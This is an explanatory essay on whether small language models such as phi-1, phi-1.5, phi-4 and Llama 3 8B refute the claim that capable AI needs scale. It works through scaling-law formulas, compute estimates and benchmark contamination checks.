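# Small language models as evidence against the need for scale

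## What it means to say that scale is necessary

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It assigns a probability to everything that could come next after the words so far. It can answer questions, write code or work through a mathematics problem by picking one continuation after another. The best-known language models are very large, but since 2023, models with only 1 to 14 billion adjustable numbers have matched the test scores of earlier models ten to several hundred times their size. Some people conclude that capable AI does not need large scale.

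The developers of VibeThinker, a model near the bottom of that range, write in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) that they released it to prove that small models can reason far better than people had assumed. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) try to refute the assumption that increased scale drives improvements in performance. By contrast, *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) calls model scale "an indispensable prerequisite" for thorough and robust summaries. Its evidence is that larger models did better than smaller ones of the same type, which shows that size helps, but not that smaller models cannot produce such summaries. Even if Varoquaux and colleagues are right, scale could still be indispensable for some abilities while accounting for little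 of the recent progress.

"Scale" is also imprecise. A model can be small in one respect and enormous in another, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Size, text and compute

A model's size, written N, is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers whose values are set by training. Developers split a large body of text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and run the model over it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The amount of training text, counted in tokens, is D. Later models are usually compared with GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

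Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The standard estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Making a prediction costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter for every token, or

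C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10^23.

The rule in this form applies to a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so only a fraction of its parameters are active for that token. The number of active parameters replaces N in the compute estimate, but all the parameters must still be held in memory.

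Training usually has two stages. Pre-training, on a huge and varied body of text, comes first and takes most of the compute. Post-training then prepares the model for use. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on example answers. Another, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, gives the model problems to attempt and rewards it when an automatic check finds its answer correct. Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer.

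Larger models can be used at any of these points. In distillation, a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs or word probabilities of a "teacher" model. Synthetic data is training text written by a language model, such as textbook chapters or worked solutions. A large model can also help select training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the older Llama 2 to judge whether web documents met its quality requirements, then trained a filter on those judgments.

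The results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and guessing scores 25%. Most scores are pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Both can be inflated by contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in the training data. Test questions are often on the open web, where training text comes from. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for test questions, found little effect on most benchmarks, and withheld or marked the results that looked inflated.

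### Scale of what, and for what?

Scale is necessary for a capability if no model below a certain amount of scale can reach it. A claim of this kind is testable only if it specifies both the capability and the amount of scale.

In 2022 a claim of this kind looked well supported. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On MMLU, one of their examples, models with around 10 billion parameters and 10^22 operations of training compute did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion parameters and 3 to 5 × 10^23 operations clearly did. They wrote that this could imply that answering knowledge questions across many subjects "might require scaling up past this threshold", at least for dense models that cannot look things up. They also said that they were not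 claiming any specific scale to be required, and that better data might lower the scale needed.

The threshold was expressed in both parameters and compute, but the evidence could not separate the two because developers had mostly increased them together. Plotting results against either one gave a graph of much the same shape.

The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters, fewer than the models that had scored at chance, yet after fine-tuning it scores 69.4% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. If the score is sound, it refutes the claim that the benchmark needs tens of billions of parameters. It doesn't refute the claim about training compute, because Meta trained the Llama 3 family on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23, operations for the smallest model, which is more than twice GPT-3's training compute and above the whole range that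 Wei and colleagues reported. Refuting the compute claim would take a model that scores well even though its product of N and D falls below the threshold.

A claim about total development compute is harder still to refute. This total includes the training compute of the final model and of every model whose outputs, scores or weights went into making it. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter flagship, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training. The total for the 8-billion-parameter model is therefore more than 50 times its own training compute and over 120 times GPT-3's. The flagship's full compute counts, even though it had other uses, because the necessity claim is about whether anyone could have made the small model had the large one never existed. A company working out the price of one more small model should include only a share.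 A counterexample would have to be a small model whose makers used no larger model at any stage, including to write, grade or filter its data, or one whose helper models took little enough compute to keep the total below the threshold.

People who believe in scale have often meant something close to this. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's essay on GPT-3, argues that intelligence comes from applying simple learning methods to varied experience at a very large scale. It assumes that small models with the same performance exist, and asks why training has to go through large ones to find them. Gwern thinks it is easier to make something efficient once it exists. A small model built three years after a large one, with the large one's help, fits that view.

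Scale can also mean the compute used to answer a question. A model with N parameters uses roughly 2N operations to write a token, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens uses about 3 × 10^13 operations. A model of GPT-3's size that answers in 100 tokens uses about as many, 3.5 × 10^13. (Both figures leave out the compute for attending to earlier text, which grows with length.) Judging the small model by pass@k instead of pass@1 multiplies its compute by k. To refute the claim that hard problems need a lot of compute at answering time, a small model would have to solve them with short answers and few attempts.

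How far longer reasoning can substitute for a larger model is partly an empirical question. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested one family of distilled models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled difficulty. Larger models were more capable, though the gains shrank as size grew, but they did not systematically use fewer tokens to reach a correct answer. A small model may well need less compute for the problems it can solve, because it uses less compute per token.

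Each of these versions has a modest form, about a given benchmark score, and an ambitious form, about general ability. A single small model that legitimately reaches the score refutes the modest form. The ambitious form is harder to refute, for reasons Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) give in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* They distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that a model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as compute grows, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities appear as the error falls. Measurements can refute the weak hypothesis. They argue that the strong one is not falsifiable as it stands, because its supporters do not specify in advance which abilities will appear or when, and because nobody has good measures of such abilities in machines. They also cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues in which some sudden jumps in ability vanished under a different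 scoring rule, which is a reason to be wary of inferring a threshold from a single graph.

The claim that general ability needs scale is also hard to refute, because a defender can always point to tests other than the ones a small model passes. The fairest counterexample would be a small model that performs as well as a large one on a wide range of newly written tasks that its developers had not targeted. Those tasks would have to include tests of factual knowledge. Wei and colleagues thought it reasonable that a model might need enough parameters to store facts in compressed form in order to answer questions from memory, and better reasoning would not obviously remove that need.

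### What the scaling laws themselves predict

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data or compute. The most influential scaling law predicts that small models can overtake older, larger ones, so a small model that does this is not necessarily evidence against the scaling laws.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and to use only 1.8 times more text. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on around 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as GPT-3 was. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion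 tokens, on the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher on nearly every test, including 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. By 2022, then, a model with a quarter of the parameters had already produced better results, though its smaller size did not reduce the compute used to train it.

The error in their formula is the loss, L: the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. A loss of 2.00 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%. The formula is

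L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from seeing only D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters raised to the power 0.34 come to about 6,650, and dividing 406.4 by that gives a size penalty of 0.061. Its 300 billion training tokens raised to the power 0.28 come to about 1,635, which makes the data penalty 0.251. The predicted loss is therefore 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251, or 2.00. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the same steps give 1.69 + 0.175 + 0.084, or 1.95. The smaller model has a lower predicted loss because its data penalty is a third of GPT-3's, which more than offsets a size penalty nearly three times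 as large.

The original fit of these constants was faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and that the published constants had been rounded too coarsely (β was really about 0.2849). Correcting only the rounding changes the two losses to 1.98 and 1.94 and leaves their order the same. The full refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which reverses the order of the losses.

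| Fit and model | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit: GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.69 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Original fit: 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.69 | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |
| Original fit: 1 billion parameters, unlimited text | 1.69 | 0.354 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Epoch AI refit: GPT-3 | 1.817 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
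| Epoch AI refit: 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.817 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 |
| Epoch AI refit: 1 billion parameters, unlimited text | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0 | 2.17 |

The refitted constants suggest that GPT-3's shortage of training text hurt its performance less than the original constants implied, so the small model gains less from having more text. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 70 trillion tokens to match GPT-3 under the refitted constants, compared with about 2.6 trillion under the original ones.

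A gap of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful, though, because Besiroglu and colleagues had to read each loss from the color of a dot, which limited their precision to about 0.01 per point. Both models also lie far outside the data behind the formula. The largest run had about 16 billion parameters and the longest used about 500 billion tokens, so GPT-3 is some 11 times larger than any model in the data, and the small model's training text is 30 times longer than any used there. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), which later extracted data from the same graph, agreed with Epoch AI that the original team had greatly overstated the precision of the exponent for dividing compute between model size and training text. It did not overturn the finding that the two should grow together. The scaling law is best read as predicting about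 the same loss for both models, since the small one has 22 times fewer parameters but used 2.3 times the training compute.

The small model was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 in the usual rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues' work. Under that rule, the same 7.2 × 10^23 operations would train a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, and its predicted loss under the refit would be 1.97, compared with 2.02 for the small model. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers deliberately go far past it because the extra training happens only once, while a smaller model uses less compute for every answer.

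More training text can make up for a smaller model only up to a limit, as the table shows. Adding text shrinks the data penalty toward zero but does not change the size penalty. Even with unlimited text, a model with 1 billion parameters would have a loss of 2.04 under the original fit and 2.17 under Epoch AI's refit, both worse than GPT-3's. Matching GPT-3's loss would take at least about 1.4 billion parameters under the original fit and about 6 billion under the refit. The formula therefore implies that the finished model needs a minimum number of parameters to match GPT-3's loss, but that minimum is well below GPT-3's size.

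### What the formula leaves open

The minimum applies to one way of training, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to models trained on one mixture of web pages, books, news and code. "GPT-3" in the table therefore means a model with GPT-3's size and token count, trained their way. The real GPT-3 was trained on different text with a different method. Better text could change the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same balance between size and data on two other collections, one of web text and one of code, which suggests that the balance is fairly robust. That finding is weak evidence about text selected or written expressly to teach. Besiroglu and colleagues mention later work in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters depended on data quality.

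Distillation departs further from the conditions under which the formula was fitted. Ordinary text shows a model only which token came next. A teacher model can supply a probability for each possible token, or write out the intermediate steps that human authors tend to skip. The formula has no term for a teacher. A distilled model with 1 billion parameters might reach a loss below 2.04, which would weaken the claim about parameters but not the claim about total development compute.

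A small model can also do well on a benchmark despite a poor loss, because loss is an average over every token in a huge variety of text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with, say, school mathematics. In one experiment, Meta's developers added the training problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, to the last phase of pre-training. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on held-out GSM8K questions rose by 24%, while the 405-billion-parameter model's gain was negligible. For the released models, they left benchmark training sets out of that phase so that the scores would reflect more general learning.

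## phi-1: a small coding model trained on synthetic textbooks

In 2023, language models with around 125 million parameters could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English was too complex for such models or whether ordinary training text covered too many subjects. The two Microsoft researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Because the large models tended to repeat themselves, each story had to use a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from about 1,500 basic words. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, wrote several paragraphs of consistent and almost perfectly grammatical English. One test prompt described a girl who tastes her friend's soup and makes a face. In the continuation by GPT2-XL,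 which has 1.5 billion parameters, the friend shouts, "Your soup has to be fresh like your daughter". In the continuation by a model with 28 million parameters, he apologizes and offers her bread and cheese. The breadth of ordinary training text had been much of the problem, though the small models could write only children's stories.

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to programming. Their team at Microsoft, which included Eldan and Li, built phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python functions.

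### The recipe and its cost

The team thought ordinary code was poor teaching material. Many files can't be understood without other files, or only set constants and arrange buttons, and the interesting algorithms are often buried in badly documented functions. The team wanted text more like a good textbook, and assembled it from three sources.

The largest of phi-1's training datasets came from existing code. The team started with over 35 million Python files and samples, about 35 billion tokens in all, from public code collections and the question site Stack Overflow. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 of them for their educational value to a student learning basic coding. The team then trained a small classifier to predict these ratings and used it to filter the full collection down to about 6 billion tokens.

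GPT-3.5 wrote the rest of the training data. It produced just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks, which alternate between explanations and code. To avoid repetition, the team varied the topic and the intended reader. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 exercises (about 180 million tokens), each describing a function and then giving its code. The team varied these by constraining the functions' names.

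Pre-training on the filtered code and the textbooks took 24,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. That is 50.3 billion tokens, or about eight passes over the data. Fine-tuning on the exercises added at most 3.1 billion more. Repeated tokens take as much arithmetic as new ones, so phi-1's training compute was about 6 × 1.3 billion parameters × 53.5 billion tokens, or 4.2 × 10^20 operations.

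The natural comparison is StarCoder, an open code model released a month earlier. It has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens. The same rule gives 9.3 × 10^22 operations, about 220 times as many as for phi-1. The gap in GPU time was wider. *StarCoder* (2023) reports 320,256 GPU hours for the base model and 3.5% more for the final version, while phi-1 took at most 824 GPU hours on the same type of chip. But StarCoder was trained on many programming languages, so only part of its compute went into Python.

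phi-1 was therefore small in parameters, in text and in training compute, but not in total development compute. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. If that is right, writing nearly 1.2 billion tokens took it about 4 × 10^20 operations, as many as the whole training of phi-1. If training GPT-3.5 took at least as much compute as training GPT-3, the total comes to more than 750 times phi-1's own training compute, before counting GPT-4.

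### Scores before and after the exercises

The main test was HumanEval, which OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It has 164 hand-written problems. Each gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, and the model has to write the rest. A solution counts only if it passes all the problem's automatic tests, which average 7.7 per problem. The problems vary greatly in difficulty. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts one that asks only for the length of a string with a deliberately confusing one about cars passing each other on an infinite road, whose answer is simply n². None of the problems requires a model to build or maintain a large program.

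Phi-1 scored 29% after pre-training and 50.6% after fine-tuning on the exercises. StarCoder scored 33.6%, or 40.8% with a more helpful prompt. GPT-3.5, which had written the exercises, scored 47%, and GPT-4 scored 67%. A 350-million-parameter version of phi-1, built the same way, scored 45%. CodeGen-Mono, an older code model of that size, had scored 12.8% after training on 577 billion tokens.

Removing almost three-quarters of the parameters lowered the score by less than 6 points, while leaving out the exercises lowered it by more than 21. The exercises could have raised the score by teaching the model to program or by preparing it for this particular test, and Gunasekar and colleagues argue for the first explanation. They show, with a handful of examples rather than a success rate, that fine-tuning on the exercises improved phi-1's use of Pygame and Tkinter, libraries for games and windowed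 programs, even though neither library appears in the exercises. They suggest that fine-tuning helped the model reorganize what it had learned in pre-training.

Larger models could also benefit from this sort of training. WizardCoder, a version of StarCoder fine-tuned on synthetic instructions, came out in the same month as phi-1 and scored 57.3% on HumanEval. On MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, it scored 51.8%, below phi-1's 55.5%. Phi-1's 17-point lead over StarCoder on HumanEval is therefore weak evidence about the effect of extra parameters, because phi-1 had been trained on exercises and StarCoder had not.

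### Exercises that resemble the test

Because the exercises have the same form as HumanEval's problems, the team checked whether any of those problems appeared in the exercises. They used a standard method, searching for long runs of shared words. Four HumanEval problems shared 13 words in a row with an exercise, but all four matches were false alarms.

But training data can resemble a test without copying it. One HumanEval problem is to find the two closest numbers in a list, and one of the exercises is to find the two closest holes on a line. The descriptions share few words, but both solutions sort the list, step through neighboring pairs and keep the pair with the smallest gap. A model trained on the exercise has in effect practiced the test problem. LMSYS (2023), a research group that evaluates language models, found a rephrased test problem in CodeAlpaca, another GPT-written training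 set, and warned that synthetic data may hide contamination of this kind. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls it soft contamination. It can arise without cheating, because a large model that writes hundreds of thousands of short exercises will cover most of the standard ones, and so will people who write a test.

Gunasekar and colleagues searched more thoroughly than most developers for training exercises that resembled HumanEval problems. They compared numerical representations of the code, produced by another model, that roughly capture what the code is about. They also compared syntax trees, which record a program's structure and ignore names and comments. They then deleted every exercise that was too close to a HumanEval problem and retrained phi-1 on the rest, doing this at each of four thresholds for how closely the trees had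 to match. The strictest threshold, 0.95, removed 42,500 exercises, and the loosest, 0.8, removed 354,000, or 40% of the total.

"Textbooks Are All You Need" also divided the HumanEval problems into those with a close match among the original exercises and those without one. The table gives the number solved in each group, calculated from the published percentages. StarCoder was tested with the more helpful prompt.

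| Threshold | Group of HumanEval problems | Original phi-1 | Retrained phi-1 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 with a match | 58 | 53 (74.6%) | 41 (57.7%) |
| 0.95 | 93 without | 25 | 30 (32.3%) | 27 (29.0%) |
| 0.9 | 93 with a match | 59 | 48 (51.6%) | 45 (48.4%) |
| 0.9 | 71 without | 24 | 26 (36.6%) | 23 (32.4%) |
| 0.85 | 106 with a match | 66 | 56 (52.8%) | 50 (47.2%) |
| 0.85 | 58 without | 17 | 20 (34.5%) | 18 (31.0%) |
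| 0.8 | 116 with a match | 69 | 61 (52.6%) | 53 (45.7%) |
| 0.8 | 48 without | 14 | 13 (27.1%) | 15 (31.2%) |

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that phi-1 still beats StarCoder by a large margin after its training data is heavily pruned, and that contamination, even loosely defined, does not explain its performance. Calling the margin large is generous, since the retrained model leads by 15 problems out of 164 at the 0.95 threshold but by only 6 to 8 at the other three.

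Most of the lead also comes from problems that resemble the exercises, which account for 12 of the 15 extra problems at 0.95. On the problems without a match, the retrained phi-1 is ahead by three, three and two problems as the threshold falls, and then behind by two. These differences are too small to mean anything. At 0.95, phi-1 solved five fewer of the matched problems after retraining and five more of the unmatched ones. Deleting exercises should not have taught it anything new, so the gain of five was probably chance, which could easily produce differences of two or three as well.

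StarCoder, which never trained on these exercises, also does worse on the problems without a match. At the 0.95 threshold, it solves 57.7% of the problems with a match and 29.0% of those without, so phi-1's drop between the two groups is not in itself a sign of contamination. The retrained model still leads StarCoder on the problems with a match, even though the matching exercises were removed from its training data, so memorizing them does not fully explain its lead.

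phi-1 seems better than StarCoder at the kind of short Python problem it was trained on and about equal on unfamiliar ones. This is a weaker conclusion than Gunasekar and colleagues drew, but phi-1 still reached this level with a twelfth of StarCoder's parameters and less than a hundredth of its training compute.

### Fifty new problems

The team also had a separate group write 50 new problems, designed to be unlike anything in real code or coding exercises. The group had no access to the training exercises or the finished model. One problem asks for a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every other entry, drops the small ones and removes duplicates. The team had GPT-4 grade each solution from 0 to 10 on how well its logic matched the problem, instead of running the code.

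| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on the exercises | HumanEval | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | yes | 51% | 52% |
| phi-1, small version | 350 million | yes | 45% | 45% |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | no | 34% | 51% |
| phi-1 before the exercises | 1.3 billion | no | 29% | 37% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 16.1 billion | no | 29% | 38% |
| Replit | 2.7 billion | no | 22% | 37% |
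| CodeGen-Mono, small version | 350 million | no | 13% | 19% |

Gunasekar and colleagues write that the models rank in the same order as on HumanEval and that phi-1 again scores significantly higher than StarCoder, but their figures support neither claim. phi-1 scores 0.52 and StarCoder 0.51, which is a tie on a test of 50 problems. The small version of phi-1 scores lower than StarCoder on this test, after beating it by 11 points on HumanEval.

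Partial credit raises scores on the new problems, and every model that had not trained on the exercises scored 6 to 17 points higher on the new problems than on HumanEval. Of the two models that had, one scored 1 point higher and the other scored the same. This would be expected if the exercises had raised HumanEval scores more than general programming ability. Still, phi-1 scored 15 points higher on the new problems after training on the exercises, compared with 22 points on HumanEval, so much of the benefit seems to have carried over to problems it could not have been prepared for.

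phi-1's developers acknowledged that it works only in Python, knows few of the less common libraries and could not manage something like an intricate web application. It is also sensitive to wording. It could write a neural network with three layers when asked, but failed when the same request specified four. It then tended to succeed if the prompt began with a line of code loading the relevant library. When told that a value "stays unchanged", it set the value to zero. The developers suspected that short training exercises and strict data filtering caused these failures by exposing the model to so little messy language.

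HumanEval has only one description per problem, written by an expert, so it hardly tests how well a model handles differently worded prompts. Babe and colleagues had 80 students who had taken a single programming course describe 48 simple problems in their own words. They did not test phi-1, but the small models they did test fell further behind the larger ones on the students' descriptions than on HumanEval. StarCoder's base version scored 1.7 times as high as SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on HumanEval, and 2.1 times as high on descriptions that had worked for the students at the first attempt.

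### The dispute over phi-1.5

In September 2023 the group moved from code to common sense. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) asked whether large scale was "indispensable for achieving high levels of capability". Their model, phi-1.5, again had 1.3 billion parameters. They added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on 20,000 chosen topics to phi-1's data, and trained for 150 billion tokens in all. phi-1.5 matched Llama 2 7B, a Meta model more than five times its size, on most common-sense tests. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, it scored 40.2% by writing code to work out the answers, while Llama 2 7B scored 14.6%.

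Susan Zhang, an AI researcher, suggested that phi-1.5 had memorized questions from the mathematics benchmark. She posted examples in which the model solved problems correctly when their layout matched the benchmark's but made mistakes when the layout changed slightly, and she called on Microsoft to publish the training data. Schaeffer (2023) took up the criticism in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, a satire about a model with 1 million parameters, phi-CTNL (pronounced "fictional"), that gets perfect scores by training on the tests.

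The developers responded to Zhang's claims but did not release the training data. A user, monology, asked for it on the model's download page (*Plans to release the training dataset?*) and was told that the team could not release it "at the moment". Another user, dayvidwang, could not reproduce the GSM8K result and got much lower scores with every prompt they tried (*Prompt for GSM8K evaluations*).

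None of this proves memorization. phi-1 had been just as sensitive to wording on requests that were in no benchmark, and a model that depends on a particular layout will score badly when testers don't know to use it. According to Li and colleagues, the only training text not written by a language model was 6 billion tokens of code. But they had also put samples of web text into the prompts that generated the synthetic data, which is one way that test questions could have entered the training data. Outsiders could not settle the question without access to the data. Researchers who later tested Phi models on newly written arithmetic questions did find signs of overfitting.

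Maini, a machine-learning researcher, raised a concern in a blog post that was separate from the argument about leaked questions. Someone choosing 20,000 topics for a model to study could favor those the benchmarks cover, perhaps unintentionally, and a search for copied questions would not reveal it. Maini did not accuse the team of this, but pointed out that the team's report contains almost no information about how it picked the topics. Maini also doubted the report's implication that phi-1.5's abilities had emerged without training on instructions. The model had no separate stage of such training, but Li and colleagues themselves thought its ability to follow instructions probably came from the "exercises and answers" in its textbooks.

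To see what the benchmarks didn't measure, Maini tested how well phi-1.5 predicted ordinary text from a range of sources. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, averaged 2.1 times that of OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model of the same size that does far worse on the benchmarks. That corresponds to a loss about 0.7 higher. phi-1.5 did well only on code and on question-and-answer sites like those in its training data. Maini acknowledged that the comparison is somewhat unfair to a model trained on almost no ordinary text, so he also had GPT-4 write 120 questions about internet slang. A similar-sized model trained on web pages gave answers that matched the expected ones more closely, scoring 0.228 to phi-1.5's 0.158.

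phi-1.5 was therefore a much narrower model than its scores suggested, and even the benchmarks showed some of this. On MMLU, which leans more on factual knowledge, it scored 37.6% and Llama 2 7B scored 45.3%. Researchers quoted in Semafor's *Microsoft pushes the boundaries of small AI models with big breakthrough* (2023) did not expect small models to replace the largest ones, which they thought would always be ahead.

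Still, 37.6% on MMLU is well above chance, which the 10-billion-parameter models in Wei and colleagues' survey had not beaten. phi-1.5 had about an eighth of their parameters and training compute, using 1.2 × 10^21 operations. Choosing topics to suit the test might account for some of phi-1.5's score. But Li and colleagues also trained a version on filtered web pages and code, with no synthetic text, and it reached 30.9%. MMLU has thousands of questions, so a margin of nearly 6 points over guessing is unlikely to be luck. Better data had lowered the scale at which models begin to beat chance on this test, as Wei and colleagues had said it might. However, the method used to filter that data relied on ratings from GPT-4.

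## phi-4: ahead of its teacher in mathematics, far behind on facts

phi-1 could write only short Python functions, and phi-1.5 did well mainly on text like its own training data. Their successor phi-4, which Microsoft announced in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and competes with much larger general-purpose models. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, write that it substantially surpasses its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, at answering questions in science and mathematics. They take this as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation. If they are right, a large model's abilities don't set a ceiling for the small models that learn from it.

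### Fifty kinds of synthetic text

The team designed about 50 kinds of synthetic dataset, each made by putting "seeds" (passages or questions from web pages, books, scientific papers and code) through several rounds of prompting. In one procedure, a model turned a scientific passage into a reading exercise, criticized the exercise as too easy and rewrote it. In another, a model wrote instructions for producing a piece of existing code. The team kept the instructions and code only if code regenerated from the instructions was close to the original.

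When a question had no reliable answer, a model answered it several times. The team threw out questions whose answers all agreed, because they were too easy, and questions whose answers were entirely inconsistent, because they were too hard or ambiguous. For the rest, the team used the most common answer as the correct one.

Abdin and colleagues argue that a model learns more easily from synthetic text than from human writing. A person's solution to a mathematics problem may open with the final answer, which a model cannot predict from the earlier text. When a language model writes the solution, it predicts each token from the ones before it. However, the team found human-written questions substantially more effective than synthetic ones and collected tens of millions of problems and solutions.

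Synthetic data made up 40% of the final training mixture, with 290 billion unique tokens repeated nearly 14 times. Web pages rewritten by models, another 290 billion tokens, made up 15%. Ordinary web pages made up 15%, code (some of it synthetic) 20%, and books, academic papers and similar sources 10%.

### More training compute than GPT-3

Pre-training on about 10 trillion tokens took an estimated 6 × 14 billion × 10 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^23, operations. The hardware figures fit this estimate. The official model card, Hugging Face's *phi-4*, lists 9.8 trillion tokens and 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips, so each chip would have had to perform about 2.4 × 10^14 operations per second. That is roughly a quarter of its maximum for this kind of arithmetic, a believable rate.

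phi-4 therefore has a twelfth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than two and a half times its training compute, and about 2,000 times phi-1's. Like the smallest Llama 3 model's result, its MMLU score of 84.8% counts against Wei and colleagues' threshold in parameters but not in compute.

Phi-4 still took little compute to train by the standards of 2024. Abdin and colleagues report that it equals or beats Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on many reasoning benchmarks, and that model took about 45 times as much compute to train. But phi-4's total development compute also includes GPT-4o's training, for which OpenAI has published no figure. Generating the synthetic training text took substantial compute too. A model of GPT-3's size would need about 2 × 10^23 operations to produce 580 billion tokens, not counting discarded drafts. That is a quarter of what phi-4's own training took.

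### Ahead on two benchmarks out of thirteen

The table compares phi-4 with GPT-4o and with phi-3, the previous Phi model of the same size, on 8 of the 13 benchmarks in the team's report.

| Benchmark | What it tests | phi-3 | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 31.2 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 44.6 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | 57 academic subjects | 77.9 | 84.8 | 88.1 |
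| HumanEval | short Python functions | 67.8 | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| MGSM | grade-school mathematics in several languages | 53.5 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| PhiBench | Microsoft's private test of varied skills | 43.9 | 56.2 | 72.4 |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 57.9 | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 7.6 | 3.0 | 39.4 |

phi-4 leads its teacher on GPQA and MATH and trails it on the other 11. The GPQA lead amounts to only about 11 questions, since this version of the test has 198, but figures from outside Microsoft support it. Epoch AI's *Phi-4*, a page of benchmark results, has phi-4 ahead of the November 2024 version of GPT-4o by 56% to 48% on GPQA and by 65% to 50% on the hardest MATH problems. phi-4 is behind on MMLU and on LiveBench, a mixed test. Epoch AI's overall index, which combines many benchmarks, gives the two models the same score.

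Part of the lead came from post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, phi-4 already beat GPT-4o on MATH (77.1%) but not on GPQA (47.3%). The team then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. In the first round, each output was a single token. The team looked for "pivotal" tokens, where the choice of one token sharply changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They found them by having a model complete a solution many times from different points and checking how often the completions were correct. Training on these pairs raised the GPQA score to 53.6%, and a second round, with whole answers that GPT-4o had judged, raised it to 56.1%.

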